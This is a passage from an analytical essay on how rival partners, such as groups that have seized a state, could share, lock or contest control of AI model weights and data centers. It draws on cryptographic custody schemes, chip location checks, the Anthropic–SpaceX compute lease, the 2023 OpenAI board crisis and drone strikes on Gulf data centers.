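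An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), set a higher standard, under which no group could extract a usable model with less compute than training from scratch. At 60%, the tested design may not meet that standard. Methods for filling gaps in a model could also improve, because engineers have legitimate uses for them. *All is Not Lost* (2025), for example, compares ways to replace layers lost when machines fail during training.

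The bigger difficulty for A, B and C is that the design depends on no participant having much of the compute. The chance that a cheat collects a matching set is roughly (*T* − 2)(3*pR*)*ˢ*, where *T* is now the number of rounds, *p* the cheat's share of the machines, *R* the number of copies of each part and *S* the number of parts. With 20 parts, ten copies of each and a million rounds, a cheat with 1% of the machines has a chance of about 0.0035%. But the formula no longer implies any protection once 3*pR* reaches 1, which happens at a little over 3% of the machines, and A has far more than that.

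### Requiring several partners to agree

Encryption can protect a model without leaving its parts in usable form. The basic tool is secret sharing, and the best-known version is by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. If the secret is the number 5, it can be encoded as a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as *y* = 5 + 3*x*. Partner A gets the point at *x* = 1, where *y* is 8, B gets the point at *x* = 2, where it is 11, and C gets the point at *x* = 3, where it is 14. Any two partners can draw the line and read off the 5. One partner alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.) A curve that takes six points to fix would require six holders to agree.

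The partners could encrypt the weights file and share out the key in this way. But when two of them combine their points to run the model, the key and then the weights appear in full on someone's machine. If the machine is A's, A can keep both, so secret sharing protects the file only until the partners open it.

Secure multi-party computation avoids this by never putting the pieces back together. Suppose one weight is 7. The partners hold random-looking shares that add up to it, say 12 for A, −9 for B and 4 for C. To multiply the weight by an input of 10, they each multiply their own share by 10, which gives 120, −90 and 40. These add up to the correct answer, 70, and nobody has seen the 7. Much of a model's work is multiplication and addition of this sort. Other steps are harder and require the partners' machines to exchange several rounds of messages. Every partner has to help compute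 each token, so any of them can stop the model by unplugging a machine, just as either officer could block a Thor missile launch by withholding a key.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result. Martic and colleagues describe how a group could use it for shared control:

1. The partners create an encryption key and divide the power to decrypt among themselves.
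2. They encrypt the weights and hand them to A.
3. A's data center runs the encrypted model without being able to read it.
4. The answer comes out encrypted, and the partners must cooperate to read it.

A could run the model as often as it liked under this arrangement but would get only gibberish unless the others agreed to help.

The guarantees depend on who the partners are. Some of the faster three-party systems assume that the parties won't collude, which is hard to rely on when they have just conspired to seize a state. Many systems also assume that everyone follows the protocol, even if some try to see data they shouldn't. Protecting against partners who send false numbers adds considerable overhead.

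### What encrypted computation costs

Running a large model this way is still far too slow to be useful. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems published since 2022. The largest model anyone had run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record that had stood since 2024. The paper also projected what some of the main systems would need to produce a single token with larger models.

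| System | Method | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties and a dealer who prepares keys | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA | Three parties | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | Two parties, partly homomorphic | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS, 32 requests together | Homomorphic | 8 minutes | 44 minutes |
| NEXUS, one request | Homomorphic | 4 hours | 23 hours |

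An ordinary server takes a few hundredths of a second per token for a model with 70 billion parameters, so the slowdown is between a thousandfold and a hundred-thousandfold. With SIGMA, the fastest, a 1,000-token answer would take about 32 hours. SIGMA's figure also excludes the time to transfer about 1.4 terabytes of prepared keys, which would take 20 minutes over a fast local network. A dealer has to prepare those keys, and no partner would want to leave that job to another.

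These are projections from smaller models, and the systems differ so much in what they protect that Das and colleagues found only one directly comparable pair among 1,891. But even a tenfold error would not change the conclusion. Adding partners also slows the systems further. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports tests in which going from two parties to five raised the time for very small models from under a second to several seconds, before any network delays.

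The methods are improving. *FuseFSS* (2026) beats SIGMA by about a fifth to a quarter, running GPT-2, a small and long outdated language model, on a 128-token input in about one second. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 25 seconds on eight H100 chips to read a 128-token prompt with an 8-billion-parameter model under homomorphic encryption. It hid the user's prompt from the server but left the weights unencrypted. Work in this field usually aims to protect the prompt, because customers worry about their privacy. Hiding the weights is harder, and partners who want to keep them from each other need a method that does this.

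### Weights that decrypt only on approved chips

Confidential computing is much faster because the chip does its arithmetic on ordinary, unencrypted numbers inside a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It relies on remote attestation, a procedure by which a chip proves to somebody far away what it is and what software it is running. In outline:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and vouches for it with a certificate.
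2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it.
3. A key server elsewhere checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved list.
4. If both are in order, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights, and the chip unlocks them inside the protected area.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much processors with such protection slow down Meta's Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. Throughput fell by less than 10% and delays grew by less than 20%. The paper calls this kind of hardware the only pragmatic way to protect a language model in use, which is fair since the alternative takes minutes per token.

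The partners could combine it with secret sharing. Each of them would run a key server holding one share, and the approved software would have to request the key again every hour. If B stopped supplying its share, the model in A's data center would shut down within the hour. B would then have some of the power over A that A has over B, even with no chips in the data center.

That only works if the protection withstands A, who owns the machines. Researchers have broken some of these protections, and Intel and AMD have replied that their products are not meant to prevent attacks by somebody with physical access to the machine. That limit may be reasonable for a bank renting servers from a reputable cloud company, but it leaves B exposed, because A has constant physical access and a strong motive to use it.

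### Finding chips and switching them off

The partners could restrict the chips instead of the weights. A location check uses the same signing ability as remote attestation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which answers with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometers from the server. Developers have demonstrated this on Nvidia's H100.

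Among partners, location checks would mainly build trust. B and C could confirm that A's chips were where A said they were and had not been moved to an undisclosed second site. Secret compute is one thing that could destabilize the 40–35–25 group. But B and C would learn little from the checks about chips that were never on the list.

American politicians want location checks for a different reason, which is to stop smugglers from getting AI chips into China. Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, but in a light version that accepted companies' existing security practices and did not force them to build in location tracking or remote shut-off. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security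 Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House committee on China still described the bill as requiring location verification. The bill would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards.

Nvidia's position has shifted over the year. In March, an industry association it belongs to called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. In October, the company told a reporter that the known diversion of controlled chips was insignificant. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports a different account from Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill. He says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course track its chips, though they never put this in writing. The article adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. At the end of November, the company announced that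 smaller cloud providers outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are.

By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century, but the act was not yet law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Shortly before news of the agreement came out, one advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) gave up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

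The act would let officials find a chip but not disable it. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate and to check it before going online. That would come close to a remote shut-off, because the licensing office could decline to renew a license. If A, B and C had taken over a country other than the United States and filled its data center with American chips, Washington would in effect be a fourth partner. If they had taken over the United States, they would also fight over the licensing office.

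### MacAskill's proposal for shared custody

The philosopher William MacAskill combines several of these ideas in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan for governments to build AGI together. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the data centers would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries.

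MacAskill worries that the United States might take full control of the data centers once AGI exists. He therefore proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founding member a part, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. He suggests using Shamir's secret sharing or a similar method. The data centers would also have kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members could access.

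Under the plan, the members have different powers over votes, keys and switches:

- **Votes.** The United States has 52%, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major ones, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. So the United States can block any major decision, and so can any four founders.
- **Keys.** If each founder holds one equal part, any six can decrypt the weights and any four can refuse. The United States has no special standing here. Six of the other members could decrypt the weights without it, and it could not decrypt them alone.
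- **Switches.** The plan does not say whether one government could use a kill switch by itself. If it could, New Zealand would be able to halt the whole project, and so would anyone who managed to threaten or bribe its leader. If several had to agree, the switch would be safer but slower, and the United States would have more time to disconnect it.

The arrangement protects best against a government that wants to act before the others have agreed to anything. Once six founders have decrypted the weights and the model is running in an American data center, American soldiers could enter it. Whether they would get the weights depends on the protected chips described above. The other members could then try the kill switch, but it would work only if it still responded and the United States had not already saved a copy elsewhere. The company that trained the model for the project, probably also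 American, would have handled the weights too.

MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he concedes that the United States might not put up with kill switches. He offers a milder variant by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own at any time. This would be easier to accept because a country with 2% of the chips could deprive the project of only 2% of its compute, and the United States would still have the chips it owned.

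### The same schemes among three partners

Which of A, B and C can block the others depends mostly on how many of them must agree. In each row of the table, A owns the data center, nobody has an ordinary copy unless noted, and the protection works as designed.

| Arrangement | Who can run the model at A's site | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has an ordinary copy | A | A |
| All three key shares needed | All three together | Any one of them |
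| Any two key shares needed | A with B or C | A, or B and C together |
| Multi-party computation by all three | All three together | Any one of them, at any token |
| A has a copy, and B has a shut-off code for the chips | A | A or B |

Under a two-out-of-three rule, the model survives if one partner dies or loses a share. But the rule also lets A and B carry on without C, which could make them a safe pair in the 40–35–25 group. Requiring all three shares protects C, but it also lets C block the others whenever it wants a better deal. An accident to one partner would then destroy everyone's access unless there was a spare share, and the partners would have to decide who kept it.

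A also has ways around a lock that B and C do not. If B and C refused to provide their shares, A could use its chips to train another model, or download an open one that was some months behind. A would lose time and model quality, which might be enough to make it negotiate in the first weeks of a crisis. After a year, the lock would give B and C much less leverage.

### Who holds the keys to the locks

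All of these schemes require trusting somebody. Remote attestation relies on the manufacturer's signature, so anyone who can sign on the manufacturer's behalf can make an unprotected machine look like an approved one, and the key servers will send it the key. Chips also accept updates to their firmware, the basic software built into them, if the updates carry the manufacturer's signature. Whoever controls the signing could therefore issue a version that ignores B's hourly renewal or the shut-off code. The people who hold decryption keys, approve software and sign for chips then have custody of the model, and some of them may never have met A, B or C.

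In MacAskill's plan, this favors the United States, the country that the safeguards are meant to restrain. Nvidia is an American company, and a government willing to seize a data center would presumably also be willing to pressure Nvidia. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could retaliate by withholding chipmaking equipment and parts, but that would only limit the chips the United States could get later, not the ones already running.

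Existing products show that a customer can keep weights encrypted on rented processors with modest overhead, as long as the processors' owner does not attack the hardware. The evidence for dividing a model among its users comes from small models, and the evidence for joint computation covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. MacAskill's arrangement is only a proposal. No published test covers the situation B would face, where the person the lock must keep out owns the building, employs the engineers and can send the police to the chipmaker's local office.

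## Companies that own the weights and rent the computers

Anthropic runs its Claude models mostly on other companies' machines, and several of those companies sell competing models. Since May 2026 it has rented computers from SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Claude's behavior "misanthropic and evil" in February. Leases like this are the closest public parallel to partner B running its model in partner A's building.

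SpaceX has no right to use Claude for its own business, though. It is in the same position as A when B still has the only copy of the weights, and each needs the other to earn anything.

### The lease of Colossus 1

Musk's AI company, xAI, built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train its own model, Grok. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. By then Grok had too few users to fill the site, and xAI was moving its training to a larger one, Colossus 2. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* cites a report that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' potential, although it was unclear how much of this was due to low demand. Anthropic, meanwhile, had too little computing power. It had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate, and it had to limit how much customers could use Claude.

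On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would lease all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity. (A's data center in the earlier estimates resembles this site.) Anthropic then raised its usage limits. It already had the model its customers wanted, so leasing computers was enough to let more of them use it.

Musk soon added a condition, writing on X that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

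Both companies later described a different exit to regulators, in which either side can leave on 90 days' notice without showing that anyone was harmed. If that is the only exit, SpaceX would break the contract by reclaiming the chips overnight. But its staff could disconnect the machines first, and the legal dispute would come afterward. A tenant may therefore worry about a right that exists only in a post on X, because the person claiming it has physical custody of the machines.

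### How long the lease lasts

SpaceX had to disclose the terms of its computing deal with Anthropic because it was about to sell shares to the public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported from SpaceX's May 20 filing that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June. A week later, Musk wrote that SpaceX had not made a multiyear commitment. According to NDTV, he described a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice "thereafter", said SpaceX had asked for the short term, and added that it might need the chips back if compute became very scarce.

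The minimum in the filings was six months, not the nine or more that this suggests. Under the terms in SpaceX's final prospectus, from June, either side could give notice after the first three months. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* adds the 90 days' notice to those three months to get Musk's 180 days. By then the agreements covered about 325,000 chips across both Colossus sites, so Anthropic was paying roughly $3,850 per chip per month, or a little over $5 an hour.

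The terms changed again in the autumn. On October 26 Anthropic filed its own prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the main terms. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX over terms extending into 2029. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

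*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings. The monthly payment had risen to about two and a half times the June rate. Either side could still leave on 90 days' notice, but neither could now give that notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. The prospectus names only the months, so the earliest possible end falls between early April and about May 1 for the first agreement, and between the end of May and the end of June for the second. Anthropic had gained much more capacity and a few more months in which SpaceX could not end its access.

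### Why the published totals differ

Press reports put Anthropic's spending anywhere from $7.5 billion to $900 billion. Some figures cover only SpaceX and others cover every supplier, and the reports differ in how they count cancelable spending.

| Covers | Total | Date in 2026 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $7.5 billion | May | Six months at $1.25 billion |
| SpaceX | Nearly $45 billion | May | Three years at about that rate |
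| SpaceX | $84.5 billion | September | Reuters' figure from Anthropic's confidential draft |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | October | All agreements, if they run to full term |
| All suppliers | At least $518 billion | September | A decade of spending, from the confidential draft |
| All suppliers | $542–567 billion | October | $417 billion of agreements plus reserved capacity |
| All suppliers | Up to $807 billion | October | MarketWatch's sum of commitments and possible spending |
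| All suppliers | $895.4 billion | November 2 | Signed purchases and leases |
| All suppliers | $900.9 billion | November 10 | Commitments in a later amendment |

The October prospectus left the total blank, so journalists calculated their own. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating MarketWatch's sum as a fixed liability. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that the November 2 amendment filled in the total, which excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic might pay under arrangements with no fixed amount.

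The balance of power between landlord and tenant depends more on the binding part of the SpaceX figure than on the maximum. If either company gives notice as soon as it can, Anthropic owes at most seven months' rent from December 2026, or about $22 billion. The other $100 billion or so depends on both companies choosing to continue the deal.

### Who could afford to walk away

SpaceX told the SEC in June that it did not depend on Anthropic. It argued that the shortage of advanced chips would make other customers easy to find, and that it could also use the capacity for its own models. The claim had a legal purpose, because a company must normally publish a contract on which its business substantially depends.

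SpaceX's accounts since then make the claim harder to accept. In the third quarter, one customer provided 34.5% of its revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified the customer as Anthropic. Google also rents capacity, paying about $920 million a month according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that the two companies were providing more than half of SpaceX's income by late November. Musk had told engineers that wasting chips was a firing offense, and had sidelined some of SpaceX's own AI projects.

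When SpaceX rents computing time to Anthropic, it can't use that time for Grok. The higher the rent, the more income SpaceX gives up if it uses the time to compete with its tenant instead. But Colossus was already built, and it would earn nothing if it sat idle.

Anthropic depended heavily on SpaceX as well. It spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives a nine-month total of $18.8 billion, which leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter. If SpaceX's large customer was Anthropic, about half of this went to SpaceX. Anthropic attributed its operating loss that quarter mainly to its donation program and to $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs much more than compute under its multiyear contracts. The $5 billion nearly matches what SpaceX received, which suggests that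 much of the short-term capacity was in Memphis, although this is only an inference from two companies' accounts.

According to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested in November that SpaceX could exploit this if data center capacity became scarce, by canceling the contract and offering a new one at two or three times the price. In his view, Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He thought newly elected governors might slow data center construction. The next governor of Texas, for example, had campaigned for a pause in approvals.

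This is the holdup problem that Hart and Moore analyzed with their yacht example, but SpaceX could demand only so much. Doubling the rent would raise it to $6.2 billion a month, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter averaged about $5.7 billion a month. Anthropic would lose money by agreeing unless its revenue had grown a great deal by then. But it had about $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could pay a very high rent for a few months while it looked for other machines.

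Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap. Three days later, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts circulated on X. According to the summary, Anthropic did not plan to keep the contract beyond mid-2027. Clubic's *Anthropic pourrait abandonner rapidement son partenariat avec SpaceX* reports that Musk wrote that SpaceX would be glad to have the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite to happen. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) found no report that either side had given notice. The case is therefore evidence of what each side can threaten, but not of what happens after a provider cuts off a customer.

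It also gives A less reason for restraint than it might seem to. SpaceX puts up with Anthropic because Anthropic's customers pay for Claude, which SpaceX can't sell without Anthropic. If SpaceX had its own copy of the weights and was free to use it, it could try to serve those customers itself. Once A has its own copy, it is free to use it.

### What a notice period is worth

Anthropic could copy its weights to another data center well within the 90-day notice period. Finding enough available chips there would be much harder, but the notice gives it time to look. Roytburg quotes Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, who assumed that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. If A cut off a partner without warning, the partner would need the same plans ready on the first day.

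SpaceX has several reasons to honor the notice period. If it didn't, Anthropic could sue for damages, and SpaceX's new shareholders would lose a large part of the company's income. Google and the AI developer Reflection AI, which have similar exit clauses, would also see how SpaceX treated a tenant. These restraints work even though SpaceX and Anthropic don't particularly like each other.

Partners who had seized a state would have hardly any of this protection. There would probably be no independent court, and A would have no market of future tenants to impress, only C and perhaps a few officials. C would probably become warier of A after seeing B evicted, which might restrain A a little, but C could also be helping A evict B. A company that loses a lease loses revenue, while a partner who loses this kind of struggle might go to prison or be killed, so the partner would have more reason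 to strike first.

Even though courts could enforce the contract, outsiders doubted that it settled everything. Gene Munster, an investor, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years. He worried mainly that Musk might change his mind, which he thought mattered more than the contract's wording. In July, Begeek reported that Musk had promised not to sabotage Anthropic. For Anthropic, such a promise supplements a contract, but B would have to rely on it entirely.

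### Suppliers that are also rivals

Anthropic rents computers from several of its competitors, including SpaceX. Its prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers, competitors, investors and customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's warning that many of the companies it competes with for compute develop their own models and have far more money. If Anthropic can't get enough compute, it may be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* also reports a concern that cloud companies could favor their own models in pricing or access to computing capacity.

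A company that rents computers to Anthropic could do this without cutting off its access. It could deliver new chips late, give its own researchers the best machines or raise the price of extra capacity. A could treat B the same way, and B would find it hard to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary shortage.

Anthropic has tried to protect itself by using many suppliers. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, it wrote software that distributes its work across chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If one supplier raises its price, Anthropic can move some of the work to the others, provided they have room. It is also developing an arrangement called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the land and electricity for a data center and run it day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. This would reduce its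 dependence on companies that sell rival models, but Anthropic would still rely on whoever supplied the power.

The longer contracts are safer for Anthropic but leave it less free. A Wall Street Journal breakdown, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, lists $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, all payable "regardless of actual usage". Infobae says these contracts mostly cannot be cancelled unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it. By contrast, either Anthropic or SpaceX can leave their contract within months.

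Renting from several providers protects a company less if one event can affect them all. Most of Anthropic's data centers are in the United States. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports that the company considers itself vulnerable there to new regulations, bans on data centers and power failures. Anthropic also expects its fame to attract opposition to projects linked to it, and it is expanding abroad to reduce these risks. The prospectus lists the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan as another risk, which factories elsewhere may not reduce soon.

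Sometimes a landlord wants to provide the machines but can't. Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* describes how the cloud company Oracle invoked force majeure, a claim that events beyond its control excuse it from a contract, over a New Mexico campus meant for OpenAI. Environmental groups and regulators had made it hard to secure electricity there. B could likewise pressure A through the people who approve its power supply.

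### OpenAI's board and Microsoft, November 2023

Microsoft was in a stronger position than SpaceX, because it rented computers to OpenAI and also had a license to use OpenAI's models. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board controlled the company and had the legal right to do this. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

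However, Microsoft had most of what it would need to continue without OpenAI's board. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which was then its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft had a license to use OpenAI's technology, and GPT-4 was already running in Microsoft's products. The license's one large exception was artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it.

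Microsoft lacked only the people who could build the next model. On November 20 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Nadella said in an interview that Microsoft would have the rights, people, computing power and data to carry on even if OpenAI disappeared.

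Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. They had been about to be left with a company that still owned its weights but had almost no staff and ran on computers owned by Microsoft, which had offered to hire its employees.

Microsoft's data centers only partly explain the outcome. Microsoft did not publicly threaten to cut OpenAI off, and many employees were loyal to Altman and had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares depended on the company's survival. Microsoft's assets mattered mainly because they made its job offer to OpenAI's staff believable. Researchers who moved there could have kept working with much of the same technology on the same machines, whereas at a company without chips or a license they would have had to start again.

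For A, B and C, the case suggests that a partner who has the data center and a copy of the model may also be able to attract the staff. B might then lose its engineers even if A does nothing to B's copy of the model. Anthropic has tried to settle in advance who controls the company. According to its prospectus, a trust has the power to elect most of the directors, while a company formed by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on other matters. However, OpenAI's board also had clear legal authority in 2023, but the staff and the main supplier would not accept its decision.

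#### How OpenAI loosened the dependence

OpenAI spent the next two years finding other companies to rent computers from. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive position for a right of first refusal, which let it offer to provide any new capacity before OpenAI went elsewhere. Microsoft gave up this right too in a restructuring that October, and OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. A few days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

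Microsoft kept its access to the technology, however. The October agreement extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, added models developed after artificial general intelligence is reached, and left Microsoft with a stake of about 27% in the company. OpenAI could replace a compute supplier by paying another one, but it had no comparable way to end Microsoft's access to the models. B would have the same problem with a copy it had already given A.

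### When the government overrules both

In June 2026 the US government imposed export restrictions, and Anthropic complied by disabling two of its models for all customers. Anthropic still had the weights of both models and its contracts for the machines, and SpaceX could not yet give notice on the Memphis lease. The government did not need the weights or the chips to make the models unavailable.

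Export restrictions normally concern foreigners, but American customers lost access too. A company that can't reliably tell which users are foreign may find it safer to turn off a model for everybody. How broadly an order applies in practice therefore depends on how precisely the company can comply.

Legal authority mattered more than control of the weights or compute in this case, but only because Anthropic obeyed the order. Its executives, bank accounts and most of its data centers are within reach of American courts, and the company was preparing to go public. Someone running a hidden copy on eight chips might have ignored the order. The government would then have had to find the machines, and control would again have depended on who physically held them.

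If A, B and C had taken over a government, they would fight over the power to issue such orders as well as over the data center. Suppose B runs the ministry that licenses exports and A owns the chips. B could order A to shut down, but the order's effect would depend on how willing A's engineers, the electricity company and the police were to carry it out. If those people still followed the law out of habit, B might be much stronger than its share of compute suggests. A would then have good reason to remove B from the ministry before trying to cut off its access to the computers.

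### Chinese models on American chips

Some data center owners hardly care whose model their machines run. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) describes how American companies rent data centers full of American chips to businesses that offer Chinese models worldwide. At least 16 providers based outside China sell access to DeepSeek's latest model. One is Amazon, which also invests in Anthropic. Nvidia publishes resources that help customers run Chinese models on its chips.

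DeepSeek was short of chips to serve its own customers, but because it had published its weights, other companies could run its models on their machines without asking permission. Bresnick argues that this arrangement brings Chinese developers revenue and gives China more influence abroad, even though American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centers.

This is the best commercial evidence for the value of a copy of the weights. A developer with too little compute can still reach a worldwide market if enough compute owners will run its model for a fee. These owners compete with each other and take whatever work pays, whereas proponents of the infrastructure position tend to treat them as if they acted together.

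The US government has so far restricted who may use the chips more than whose models run on them, as in the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. An American company serving a Chinese model is a different case, and Bresnick expects American infrastructure to keep helping those models spread despite the rule. To stop that, Washington would have to tell American businesses which published weights they could run and check that they complied.

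B could spread its model over a dozen cloud providers in the same way. But those providers host Chinese models because nobody has penalized them for it. A could start penalizing providers within its own borders quite quickly, so B would need providers abroad and a way to keep paying them after A had frozen B's accounts.

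## Attacks, theft and power supply at data centers

A's advantage over B depends on how securely A can hold the data center. An opponent might capture the site and run it, or might only disable it so that no one can use it. If disabling it is much easier than capturing it, A could quickly lose its power over B in a fight without anyone else gaining that power.

### Who has to cooperate

A data center's owner can run it only while several groups keep doing their jobs. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), an engineering tutorial, describes computers, optical networks and energy systems as so closely linked that a site must stay within the limits of all three at once. The table adds the people involved, and its times are rough judgments based on what each group supplies.

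| Group | What it supplies | If it stops | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Accounts and job scheduling | Jobs end or never start | At once |
| Grid company or on-site plant | Electricity | The chips stop | When backup power runs out |
| Cooling and water suppliers | Removal of heat | The chips slow down or shut off | Soon, for densely packed racks |
| Network companies | Links to users and other sites | Remote users lose access, but local jobs continue | At once |
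| Technicians | Repairs | Working capacity shrinks | Over weeks |
| Guards | Control of the gate | Other people can get in | When somebody tries |
| Chip supplier | Replacements and updates | The site ages | Over months or years |

The chip supplier could act much faster if its chips had a remote shut-off.

Someone who captures the site needs all seven groups to work for them, and losing even one may stop it. If each group has a 90% chance of working for a new owner and decides independently, the chance that all seven do is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. In practice the groups would watch each other, and an owner with soldiers could replace the guards in an afternoon. The new owner could also manage without the chip supplier for a year. But A already has all seven groups working for it, while B would have to win them over during a crisis.

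### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon first said only that "objects" had hit its facilities and caused sparks and fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that around 60 services were affected. Amazon later confirmed, in a statement quoted in W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, that drones had hit the two sites directly and that a nearby strike had damaged a third site, in Bahrain.

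Iran's strikes on AWS data centers in Bahrain and the UAE damaged the buildings and their power supply, and the water used to put out the fires did further damage. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery among the services that failed. It suggests this may have been the first time anyone targeted such facilities in a war. The US military ran an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but did not disclose whether the attacks affected it.

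Amazon warned within days of the first drone strikes that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drone attacks disrupted its service in Bahrain again later that month (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). More than six months after the first strikes, over 130 computing services in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, and Amazon had restored only five in each place. These counts come from *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times.

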